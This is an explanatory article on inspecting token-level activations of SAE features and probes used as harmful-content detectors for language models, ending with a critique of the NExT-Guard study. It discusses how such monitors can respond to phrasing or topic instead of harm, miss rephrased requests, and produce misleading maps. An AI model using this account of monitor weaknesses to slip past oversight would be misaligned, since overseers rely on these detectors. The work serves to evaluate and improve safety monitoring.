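# Token-level activation inspection: checking whether a safety feature responds to the harmful words or to the text around them

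## Safety features and the question of where they fire

Token-level activation inspection checks detectors that use a language model's activations to flag harmful text. Activations are numbers the model computes while it processes a request or writes an answer, and a detector turns them into one verdict on the whole text. Inspection shows which individual words had high activations. A detector that flags a request for help with building a bomb may respond to the mention of the bomb or to the stock phrase before it, and the verdict is the same either way.

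Google already uses detectors of this kind in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detectors that pick out requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the detectors Google now uses. Their main attraction is that they need little extra computation. The model already computes its internal numbers, so the detector adds only a very small classifier, which takes less than one ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have a language model judge the text.

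### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model predicts how a text continues from what has come so far. It processes text as tokens, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are roughly whole words. Tokenizers split other languages into smaller pieces. For example, a twelve-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens.

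The standard design for these models is the transformer, a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers. Each token position has its own vector, a list of d numbers, which at first encodes only the token itself. Each layer then adds something to that vector. The hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token position.

Part of what a layer adds comes from other positions, through a mechanism called attention. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), gives a simplified formula for the output of attention at position i:

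a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all j ≤ i

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and the weight α_ij is larger the more similar x_j is to x_i. The sum stops at i, so at any position a left-to-right model has access only to that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The hidden state at "it" may have aspects of both the chicken and the road, because the word that would show what "it" refers to ("tired" or "wide") has not come yet.

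In the harmful request "Tell me how to build a bomb, please", the hidden state at "build" can contain at most a prediction that a bomb will be mentioned. The hidden state at "please" can contain information about the entire request, so a detector could find evidence of harm there even though the word itself is harmless.

### Features and probes

A hidden state is hard to interpret number by number. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, and that they pack in far more concepts than there are dimensions by letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo the packing. In the notation of Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, a paper on a detector built from SAE features, it consists of two equations:

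z = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre))

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder matrix W_enc turns the hidden state h, less a learned offset b_pre, into a vector of M numbers, where M is much larger than d. The function σ then sets most of them to zero. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and Top-K, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec uses the few remaining numbers to build ĥ, an approximation of the original hidden state.

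Coordinate z_j of z is the activation of feature j at that token. It is zero when the feature is inactive and increases with the feature's strength. Column j of W_dec is the feature's direction, and the decoder adds z_j times that column when it rebuilds the hidden state.

Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping the number of active features small, and it doesn't require anyone to label the text. For example, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for the Qwen3 models on a large collection of educational web text, with no labels for harm or anything else. Dictionaries vary greatly in size. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 6,144 features, at most eight of which can be active on a token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained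 SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. Those SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's hidden states, so the features may miss some of the information in those states.

Researchers propose a name for a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues found features this way that seemed to represent deception, security holes in code, and dangerous or criminal content. They warned against reading too much into the mere existence of such features.

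A linear probe is simpler. It is a small classifier that computes one score from a hidden state:

s = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples so that s is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. A probe is therefore built for a specific task, whereas an SAE feature exists before anyone has a task in mind. Because the probe is trained to separate the two sets of texts, it may rely on any difference between them, including style or topic.

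SAE features only partly avoid this problem. Building a safety detector means picking a few features out of thousands, usually those whose activations best separate harmful texts from harmless ones. This step relies on labels again, so it can select a feature that tracks something that merely accompanies harm in the sample.

### From tokens to a verdict

SAE features and linear probes can both give one number per token, but safety labels usually cover whole texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a single label, harmful or not, for an entire exchange between a user and a model. Labels for individual tokens are expensive and, as Fang and colleagues point out, subjective, because the harm in a token often depends on distant context. Some researchers give every token the label of the whole text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing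 Monitorability* (2026) trains its probes on answers labelled this way, so "the" and "then" in a harmful answer count as harmful too, and the training does not favour the dangerous words over the words around them.

To compare per-token numbers with a whole-text label, a detector must pool them into one value. Maximum pooling takes the highest value in the text, and mean pooling takes the average. The two can rank the same texts in opposite orders. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on four tokens of a 200-token request and zero on the rest. The maximum is 8 and the mean is 0.16. A second request with an activation of 0.2 on every token has a far lower maximum but a higher mean. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text, so Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. With maximum pooling, however, one stray token can flag an entire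 document. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a compromise, a probe that averages scores within a window of 16 tokens and takes the highest average. Other detectors use only the hidden state at the last token, since it can draw on everything before it.

A threshold then turns the pooled value into a decision to flag or not to flag, and several standard measures describe how good the decisions are:

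- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.
- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page from an online course, explains it as the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Here that means a harmful text above a harmless text; 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss.

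Researchers often use several measures together. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a probe on SAE features, chooses its settings by AUROC, and then sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of the harmless validation prompts. A 5% rate would still produce 50,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

Pooling affects both these scores and how far the per-token values can be trusted. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction to the hidden states at the last token of each text, then used it to score every token and kept the maximum. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The direction had not transferred to the other positions, so text coloured by its per-token scores would have been a poor guide to what the detector was responding to.

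*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a detector on averages over whole texts, then uses the same classifier to score each token separately. But the whole-text labels constrained only the score for the average, so many different patterns of token scores would have fitted them equally well.

### Equal scores, different tokens

An invented example shows what detection scores leave out. Suppose every harmful text in a test set resembles the request in the table below, and every harmless one is a short factual question such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Two features look promising.

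| Part of the text | Weapon feature | Instructions feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Please give me" | 0 | 0 |
| "detailed steps for" | 0 | 7 |
| "building a pipe bomb" | 7 | 0 |
| Maximum over the harmful request | 7 | 7 |
| Maximum over the harmless question | 0 | 0 |

Both features have perfect AUROC, and perfect precision, recall and F1 at any threshold between 0 and 7. Mean pooling would not separate them either. The weapon feature fires on the risky span, the run of tokens that carries the harmful content according to a person or a stated rule. The instructions feature fires on the surroundings, meaning everything else in the text. Grounding is the degree to which a feature is active on the risky span and quiet on the surroundings. Only the weapon feature is grounded, and no score for whole texts can show this difference on this test set.

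Real evaluations often stop before analyzing individual tokens. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of safety data, and leaves token-level analysis to future work. Those scores are good evidence that the probes separate the texts in these collections, but they don't show which words the probes respond to.

The first problem is false alarms. The instructions feature would flag a request for detailed steps for baking bread. A detector that responds to alarming vocabulary has a similar problem, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured in *False Sense of Security* using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Their probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these prompts. False alarms are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity, because an attacker's request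 can look much like a defender's. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the most weight when they set their thresholds.

Classifiers can also miss harmful requests that are phrased in new ways. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state in seven models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out texts from the same datasets, but fell to between 0% and 43.4% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests. Grammatical form may explain part of the drop. The harmless training texts were mostly commands and the harmful ones mostly questions, so a classifier could have learned to tell commands from questions. It would then mistake AdvBench's requests for harmless ones, because they are all commands. Training on a single pair of datasets is also unusually narrow, and Kramár and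 colleagues found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as a better probe design.

Where a safety feature fires matters even more when a system has to stop an answer while the model is still writing it. By the time the answer is finished, the user has already read it. A feature that fires on "Sure, here are the steps" would block recipes as well as weapons manuals, and one that fires only at the closing sentence would let the dangerous part through. Position also matters to a human moderator who wants to know why the system blocked a request, because highlighting the words "detailed steps for" explains little.

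### Three claims about a feature

Suppose the highlighted words are "building a pipe bomb". To conclude that the feature detects dangerous requests and that the model relies on it to recognise them, we need separate evidence for each of three claims.

The most limited claim is only about position: the feature is active on the risky span. Anyone with marked spans can check this by comparing the feature's activations inside and outside them. One measure is within-text AUROC, the chance that a random token inside the span scores higher than a random token outside it in the same text.

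A stronger claim is that the feature is active there because of the harm. A feature for the word "bomb" would be active on the span in the table, but it would be just as active on a museum label about the Second World War. To distinguish a feature for the word from a feature for the harm, researchers need minimal pairs, which are texts that differ only in the part under test. A pair can use the same word in a harmful and a harmless setting, or express the same harm in different words. A feature could in principle separate the harmful and harmless uses at the word "bomb" itself, because the hidden state there can already contain information about a museum mentioned earlier in the sentence.

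The third claim is that the model uses the feature, so that changing its value changes what the model does. Templeton and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024 between "specificity" and "influence on behavior". By their definition, a feature is specific if the relevant concept is reliably present in the context when the feature is active, even if it is not present at the highlighted token. Researchers test influence by altering the feature. He and colleagues picked out features that were active while a model was refusing a request, altered them in Qwen3 models, and found that selected features could push the models towards refusal. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This measure is crude, but it shows an effect on behaviour, which an activation map could not have shown.

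A monitor can use a feature that doesn't influence the model's output, as long as the feature's activation rises when harm is present. Correcting a model through its features does require that influence. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports near-perfect internal representations in a model whose errors the interventions failed to correct. One intervention set the SAE features for hazards to their average level in cases the model had caught.

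## How an activation map is computed and drawn

An activation map colours each token of a text according to a feature's activation or a probe's score at that token. Making one takes a single run of the model, some arithmetic and several decisions that aren't visible in the finished map. Those decisions can make the same feature look well grounded or badly grounded.

### From the text to one number per token

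The first step is to run the model on the whole text rather than an excerpt. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEfarer, a viewer that displays snippets of text and lets users test a feature on their own text. If a user copies a snippet into the test box, the activations may differ from those displayed, because the model is now running without the rest of the document.

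Researchers next choose where in the model to read activations. They can take the full hidden state after a layer, or only what one component of the layer adds to it. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On datasets not used to train the probes, those reading the attention output averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 60% for those reading the full hidden state. Researchers using an SAE have less choice, because it works properly only at the point in the model where it was trained.

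The choice of layer can matter more. The F1 of Fang and colleagues' detector rose by roughly 20 points on average when they took its features from layer 18 instead of layer 9. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Safe-SAIL*. They labelled safety features at several layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and examined which ones responded to a request about selling a child. Features in early layers responded to single words such as "child" and "sell", while those in later layers responded to concepts such as sexual exploitation. This is one case, but it suggests that a map from an early layer can show responses to individual words even when the model forms a fuller concept in later layers.

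The researcher then encodes each hidden state with the SAE and keeps only the activation of the feature of interest. A text of T tokens gives a row of T numbers. A probe gives a row like this without an SAE.

The function σ in the encoder partly determines which of these numbers are zero. Suppose that at one token the feature of interest has a value of 4 before σ is applied, and three other features have values of 6, 5 and 0.3. ReLU keeps all four values. Top-K with k = 2 keeps only the 6 and the 5, so it sets the feature of interest to zero because two other features have larger values. JumpReLU, another common choice, gives each feature its own cutoff. With cutoffs of 1, it would keep the 4 and set the 0.3 to zero.

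A blank token on a Top-K map may therefore mean only that other features were stronger there, while a ReLU map may have faint colour in many places. Brightness isn't comparable between types of SAE either, because, as Weng and colleagues note, the standard training penalty for ReLU SAEs shrinks all their activations.

### Two features on one request

The table shows invented activations for two features on the message "Thanks for yesterday. Tell me how to break into her house". Each word is one token, and so is the full stop. The risky span is "break into her house". Darker blocks mark higher values.

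| | Thanks | for | yesterday | . | Tell | me | how | to | break | into | her | house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ░ 1 | ▒ 3 | ▓ 6 | ▒ 4 | █ 7 |
| Feature B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ▓ 5 | ▒ 4 | █ 7 | ▓ 6 | ░ 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A is active on the risky span and weakly active on the word before it. Feature B is active on the phrase that introduces the request and weakly active on "break". Maximum pooling gives 7 for both, so the two would again produce the same verdict. Mean pooling gives a slightly higher score to feature B, the wrong one, at 24/12 = 2, compared with 21/12 = 1.75 for feature A.

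### Matching tokens to words

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, but a map for human readers may need one colour per word. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) assign a piece to a word if their character ranges overlap, then use the activations of the word's leftmost piece. Shah and colleagues instead average the scores of all the pieces.

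The rule for combining a word's pieces can determine whether the word is highlighted at all. If a tokenizer splits "burgle" into "bur" and "gle", with activations of 0 and 6, the leftmost piece gives 0, the average gives 3 and the maximum gives 6. Bondielli and colleagues avoided averaging because it may dilute the signal, and chose the leftmost piece because the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. That is reasonable for grammatical categories, which they studied, but riskier for a harm feature, because a left-to-right model has not yet processed the rest of the word at "bur". Colouring each piece separately avoids the problem. If a map must merge pieces, using the maximum is at least consistent with a detector that uses maximum pooling.

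Some tokens have no visible text to colour. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for writing explanations of SAE features, prints a label in place of an active whitespace token. Without the label, a feature that responds to line breaks would seem inactive.

### Colour scales

SAE activations are usually zero or positive, so one colour of varying strength is enough. A probe's raw score can also be negative, which counts as evidence that the text is harmless. If a map coloured only positive scores, readers couldn't distinguish this evidence from a score of zero. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows positive values in red and negative values in blue, with opacity indicating magnitude.

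The value that gets full colour matters even more. Suppose someone sends the harmless message "Tell me how to get to her house", and feature A has activations of 0.1 on "her" and 0.2 on "house". Dividing each activation by a maximum gives a colour strength between 0 and 1:

| Text | Activations on "her" and "house" | Divided by the text's own maximum | Divided by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... break into her house" | 4 and 7 | 0.57 and 1.00 | 0.57 and 1.00 |
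| "... get to her house" | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.01 and 0.03 |

Scaling each text to its own maximum makes these two words look almost the same in both messages, even though the activation on "house" is 35 times higher in the harmful one. On a shared scale, the harmless message is almost white.

Shah and colleagues drew their maps with a close relative of the first method, min-max scaling:

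c = (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

They scaled the colours separately for each prompt and layer, using the minimum and maximum scores found there. Every prompt therefore has at least one word in full red, however low the probe's scores on it. Their probes also gave high raw scores to harmless words such as "say", "top" and "stopped", so the scaling was not the only problem. They stress that proper normalisation is important.

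Scaling each text's activations separately helps researchers find the tokens where the feature activates most strongly within that text. To compare texts, they need one fixed scale, for example from zero to the feature's highest activation on a large reference sample.

### Thresholds

Many maps leave a token blank unless its activation passes a cutoff. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, tests its explanations of features on examples with marked tokens. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reconstructed the rule, which marks a token if its activation reaches 30% of the highest activation in the example. *SAEVerbalizer* uses 60%.

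For both features in the example, 30% of the maximum is 2.1 and 60% is 4.2. At the 30% cutoff, feature A covers exactly the risky span and feature B covers exactly "Tell me how to". Their weak activations on "to" and "break" fall below the cutoff, so both features look more selective than they are. At the 60% cutoff, feature A appears only on "into" and "house", so it seems not to respond to the verb.

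This cutoff can exclude many of the tokens on which a real feature is active. In the 127-token examples that Chen examined from Gemma-2-2B, features were active on nearly 20 tokens on average, but only about nine reached the 30% cutoff. A relative cutoff also shares the weakness of a relative colour scale. In the harmless message about getting to her house, 30% of the maximum is 0.06, so "her" would be marked with an activation of only 0.1.

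### Smoothing and averaging

A monitor that reacts to every one-token spike would raise many false alarms, so designers may smooth the values first. Exponential smoothing mixes each new activation v_t with the previous smoothed value:

s_t = α v_t + (1 − α) s_(t−1)

A smaller α gives a longer memory. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of zero, feature B changes as follows:

| | Tell | me | how | to | break | into | her | house |
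|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 2.50 | 3.25 | 5.13 | 5.56 | 3.78 | 1.89 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Smoothing moves the peak from "how" to "to", nearly doubles the value on "break", and colours the rest of the risky span, although feature B is inactive there. A reader could easily conclude that the feature responds to the burglary. The smoothed values belong in a study of when the monitor would raise an alarm, but only the raw values show where the feature is active.

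Averaging over layers also blurs a map, by producing a pattern that no single layer has. Suppose a probe at layer 8 scores 6 on "break" and 0 on "house", and a probe at layer 26 does the reverse. Their average is 3 on both words. Averaging SAE features across layers may not even make sense, because separately trained SAEs have different dictionaries, so feature 1,234 at one layer may be unrelated to feature 1,234 at another.

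Drawing a separate map for each layer keeps the information specific to that layer. Shah and colleagues drew theirs this way. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single grid with layers as rows and tokens as columns. Each cell is labelled with the feature furthest above its own average for the sentence, but coloured by that feature's raw activation. Two neighbouring cells of the same colour may therefore show different features, and a feature whose activation is steady across the sentence may never appear.

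### Special tokens and chat templates

Software normally wraps the user's words in a chat template before passing them to a chat model. The template adds markers for the beginning and end of each turn and sometimes a system prompt with general instructions. Many models are also designed for input that begins with a start-of-text token.

The start-of-text token can distort a map whether it is present or missing. Transformers tend to produce an extremely large hidden state at the first position, whatever token is there. When Chen ran GPT-2 small without the start token, the first real word's hidden state was 29.4 times as long as the median for the other tokens, and that word received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation. In the example, "Thanks" could become the darkest word on the map only because it came first. Without the start token, Chen's activations also barely correlated with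 those stored on Neuronpedia, with a median correlation of 0.082 per feature. Adding the token raised the median to 0.978.

When the start token is present, the large values fall on it instead. If it had an activation of 140 and the colour scale ran up to 140, the 7 on "house" would get 5% of full colour. The usual remedy is to mask special tokens, leaving them out of the drawing and the scale. This has to be done after the model runs, because deleting the tokens from the input changes the hidden states of the remaining words.

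Masking can also hide the activations an inspection is meant to find. For example, Neuronpedia's explanation for one feature of the model GPT-OSS-20B describes it as a strong detector of the start-of-text token. If that token is masked, the feature could look inactive on every text.

A feature that responds to the marker at the end of the user's turn is a more serious case for safety work, because the end of a request is a natural place for a detector to read activations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 on that marker and 7 on "house". If the detector takes the maximum over all tokens and the map omits the template tokens, the reader sees only the 7, although the verdict is based on the 9. Drawing the template tokens in a separate strip, or at least printing their highest activation, would reveal the mismatch.

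Software adds padding tokens to shorter texts so that it can process several texts at once. These tokens should not appear in a map or count toward a maximum. Zhang and colleagues exclude them from training and evaluation. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* lists ignoring them among the improvements that SAEfarer still needs.

### Viewing tools and their defaults

Most people will see activation maps in a ready-made viewer, whose developers have already made many of these decisions. Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million features and other directions. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes most, how often it is active, and a box for testing new text. The top-ranked examples can mislead, so the test box is more useful for checking a particular request.

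Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes a search in the other direction, where the user enters a text and the site lists the strongest features at each token. By default, it ranks features by the number of tokens they are active on. Features A and B would tie at five tokens each, and a feature weakly active on 14 tokens would rank above one strongly active on "house" alone.

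To reduce clutter, a slider hides features that are active too often, and a switch hides the start-of-text token, whose values can be large enough to obscure the others. The slider might also hide feature B, since "tell me how to" is a common way to begin a request. The search covers one SAE at a time, so comparing layers takes several searches.

The toolkit that Weng and colleagues released with *Safe-SAIL* shows only safety-related features. For each token of a query, it displays the features with the highest activations and a written explanation of each. Its database has 1,758 features, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. A feature for requests in general would probably not be among them, so someone who used only this toolkit could see feature A without learning that a detector relied on feature B.

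The toolkit also scores each explanation by the correlation between the real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. With the best of three models as explainer, the average score was 0.33. The explanations are therefore only a rough guide to where a feature is active, and the activations themselves are worth checking.

SAEfarer draws a coloured line under each token and, like Neuronpedia, shows the examples with the highest activations first. It displays only a few tokens around the peak activation. In a pilot study with five doctoral students, a common request was to see the whole text.

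Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, present a page layout that shows a unit's strongest positive and negative activations side by side. They made it for a small model of Python code in which both signs carry meaning. One of the model's units has its highest values on the keyword "for" and its lowest on the function name "sorted", so a page of only positive examples would have left out "sorted". They also list a community tool that compares two Neuronpedia features side by side.

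Lin (2026) announced interp-engine, the software that now computes Neuronpedia's activations, in *Introducing*. It can read a model at 34 standardised points, which makes it easier to compare the same point across models. Its developers checked its output against other programs on more than 50 models and found several errors in those programs. Two maps of the same feature can therefore disagree because different software computed them.

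### What a caption must state

A caption should let someone else compute the same numbers and draw the same picture. Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Gemma-2-9B is a good model for the first half of this. It names the SAE, the layer, the point within the layer and the activation function, and it states that the examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. For a safety map, the caption should state:

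- the model, the SAE or probe, the layer and reading point, the feature number and the software version
- the exact input, including any system prompt, chat template and start-of-text token, and how the researcher chose the text
- which tokens the drawing leaves out, and the highest activation among them
- how the drawing merges pieces of words
- which activation gets full colour, and whether that value is the same for every text
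- any cutoff, smoothing or averaging over layers

If feature A belonged to a real model, its caption might read: "This map shows feature 1,234 of a Top-K SAE (k = 50) on the full hidden state after layer 17. The model was run on the whole message with the start-of-text token and chat template, which are not drawn; the feature's highest activation on them was 0. Each token has one colour, set by its raw activation, from white at 0 to full colour at 7 on all texts. No cutoff, smoothing or layer averaging was applied. The message was written by hand for illustration." The caption would also need to name the model and the software.

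## Activation maps beside detection scores: the NExT-Guard study

In March 2026, Fang and colleagues published detection scores and activation maps for NExT-Guard, a detector that can stop a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. The scores are high, and the maps show features that are active on dangerous words. Fang and colleagues conclude from the maps that the features have "faithful token-level grounding".

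NExT-Guard builds on Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a safety classifier that reads a complete request or answer and then writes a verdict. Fang and colleagues reason that such a classifier must accumulate evidence of harm as it processes the text, so its hidden states should contain some of that evidence before the text ends. An SAE can then expose the evidence at each token without token-level labels. This reasoning doesn't establish where the evidence appears, because the classifier could accumulate it on the dangerous words, at the next full stop or at the last token and still reach the same verdict.

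### Choosing features by their highest activation

The method starts with a random sample of harmful and harmless exchanges from the training portions of public safety datasets, with one label per exchange. Fang and colleagues format the exchanges as plain text because hidden states at chat markers are often abnormally large, and they ignore the few template words that remain. The detector therefore uses only words that a map would normally show, which avoids one of the mismatches described earlier.

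For each SAE feature j, they take the highest activation in each text. They then compute a score from these maxima:

s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

Here μ_unsafe and σ_unsafe are the mean and standard deviation of the maxima over the harmful texts, and μ_safe and σ_safe are those over the harmless texts. Suppose the weapon feature from the pipe-bomb example has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 on harmful texts, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on harmless ones. Its score is 5/3, about 1.67. If its standard deviation on harmful texts were 6 instead, its score would be 5/7, about 0.71.

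Fang and colleagues keep the features with the highest scores, typically 32 of them. As the model writes, they compute a running risk score at each token:

c_t = Σ s_j v_j(y_t), summed over the selected features

In this formula, v_j(y_t) is the activation of feature j on token y_t. The system stops the answer as soon as c_t exceeds a threshold.

This selection does not depend on where in a text a feature is active. Shuffling a feature's activations within every text, so that its values on "building a pipe bomb" land on "Please give me", would not change each text's maximum or s_j. The instructions feature, active on "detailed steps for", would therefore also score 1.67 if its maxima had the same means and standard deviations.

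F1 ignores position too, because a streaming monitor flags a text if it raises an alarm at any token.

Fang and colleagues also ranked the features by F1, Pearson correlation and mutual information, and found very similar rankings. All of these measures use the same whole-text labels and one pooled value per text. Their agreement shows that the ranking hardly depends on the formula, but it provides no evidence about where in a text a feature activates.

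A map of a single feature can also mislead when the detector combines several. Suppose features A and B from the request about breaking into a house have scores of 1.2 and 1.5. Feature A contributes 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 to c_t on "house", and feature B contributes 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 on "how". With a threshold of 8, the detector raises the alarm at "how", before any harmful word. A map of feature A alone would look well grounded, even though the detector had responded to the phrasing of the request. Showing that the detector is grounded requires a map of c_t or of all 32 features.

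### The detection scores

Fang and colleagues tested NExT-Guard on three datasets of requests and three of answers. The table shows average F1, in percent, for NExT-Guard and the strongest competitor of each kind.

| System | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Best other streaming monitor | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Best classifier of complete texts | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, on which NExT-Guard is built | 84.4 | 77.7 |

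These leads depend partly on how the comparison treats borderline cases. The Qwen3Guard models have a third label, "controversial", besides safe and unsafe (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The Qwen3Guard scores in the NExT-Guard study are within 1.5 points of the loose-mode scores on every test set. But Zhao and colleagues found that strict mode suits Aegis better, and two of the three request collections are Aegis and its successor, Aegis 2.0.

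In Zhao and colleagues' own strict-mode measurements, Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream averages about 90.7 on the three request collections and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen about 92.3. Against these scores, NExT-Guard loses almost all of its lead over the best streaming monitor and falls behind the classifier it is built on. The two sets of measurements come from different runs, so differences of about a point mean little.

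NExT-Guard's lead on answers comes from a single collection, SafeRLHF, where it scores 88.8 and no other system in the study exceeds 63.7. On the other two collections, it averages about 82, compared with about 84 for Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream and about 85 for Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen. Strict mode raises the best Qwen3Guard score on SafeRLHF only to 70.5, so the choice of mode can't explain most of the gap.

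NExT-Guard's 25-point lead on SafeRLHF may come from adapting to that dataset's criteria for harm, if its calibration texts included some from SafeRLHF. The selected features may instead respond to a stylistic pattern in SafeRLHF's harmful answers. Either could produce the same F1. Token-level inspection would be most useful for a large lead on one dataset like this, and maps of a random sample of SafeRLHF answers could help distinguish the two explanations.

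### Features for particular kinds of harm

Fang and colleagues also tested single features as detectors for four categories of harm in Aegis 2.0: violence, sexual content, privacy and criminal planning. They flagged a text when a feature's activation passed a threshold, then plotted each feature's precision against its recall. Features with higher s_j tended to lie closer to the upper right, where both are high. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the selection favours features for specific dangerous concepts over generic keyword triggers.

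Some agreement was expected because s_j already measures how well a feature separates harmful from harmless texts, but the categories add information. A feature for "tell me how to" would be active on requests about burglary, pornography and stalking, so it would have low precision for any one category if texts from the other categories counted as negatives. The scatter is therefore evidence against features for request phrasing in general.

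A high detection score can't rule out that a feature responds only to the topic. If most privacy violations in the data concern a former partner, a feature that activates on "my ex-girlfriend" could have high precision and recall for privacy without activating on the request for her location. A feature for weapon names could do equally well on violence.

### The maps and their comparison

The maps show the activations of a few selected features on example texts, next to the output of Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. Fang and colleagues report that the features activate sharply on the dangerous spans and comparatively weakly elsewhere, and that NExT-Guard intervenes correctly. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream flags the same examples too early, in some cases even when it receives only the answer.

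These examples show that well-placed activations occur, but not how often, because Fang and colleagues chose the features and texts and did not score the maps numerically. They could have filled a figure with good maps even if only 6 of the 32 selected features were well grounded.

The comparison is also uneven, because Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard-Stream to produce a different pattern. They needed a label for every token of an answer and had only labels for whole answers, so they estimated where each harmful answer became unsafe:

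1. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models continue it many times.
2. They kept a cut as a candidate if Qwen3Guard-Gen judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial.
3. They asked a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, whether the text up to the cut was already unsafe, without guessing at what might follow.
4. They took the first token that passed both checks as the boundary, and gave that token and all later ones the label of the whole answer.

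A perfect Qwen3Guard-Stream map would therefore be coloured from the boundary to the end of the answer. For example, Zhao and colleagues show a four-sentence answer in which annotators marked the second sentence as the first unsafe one. The fourth sentence is ordinary advice about ventilation and maintaining gas appliances. The training rule would still count it as unsafe, but a grounded feature should not activate on it. Because colour on harmless words after the boundary is not an error for Qwen3Guard-Stream, its map can be compared with a feature's only by where the colour begins.

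Zhao and colleagues trained the request classifier only at the marker that ends the user's turn. Its scores on earlier tokens had no training target, so a map of those scores shows little about how well the classifier works as designed.

Such maps can be scored numerically. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, trained small classifiers on SAE features to label each token with one of seven business topics, such as customer service or healthcare. They used conversations with marked topic spans and reported two token-level scores, F1 and overlap. Overlap is the number of tokens in both the predicted and marked spans divided by the number in either.

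The classifiers' scores fell by at most five F1 points when the researchers inserted off-topic asides, removed topics or reordered sections. This tests location more rigorously than a chosen example does. But a language model wrote the conversations and marked the spans, and topics may be easier to mark than harm. The classifiers use earlier tokens as well as the current one, so good labels wouldn't prove that any single feature is grounded.

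### When the alarm comes

The study contains one measurement of position. Fang and colleagues sampled 300 answers from their test collections, and annotators marked the tokens with explicitly dangerous content, the first of which is the onset. The researchers also recorded the first token at which NExT-Guard and two other streaming monitors, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, would have stopped each answer. They divided each position by the length of the answer and compared the distributions.

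NExT-Guard's interventions had nearly the same peak and distribution shape as the marked onsets. The other two monitors intervened near the beginning of the answer much more often than marked onsets occurred there. NExT-Guard's close match is evidence against one kind of bad grounding. If it usually responded to opening phrases such as "Sure, here are the steps", its alarms would also have clustered near the beginning.

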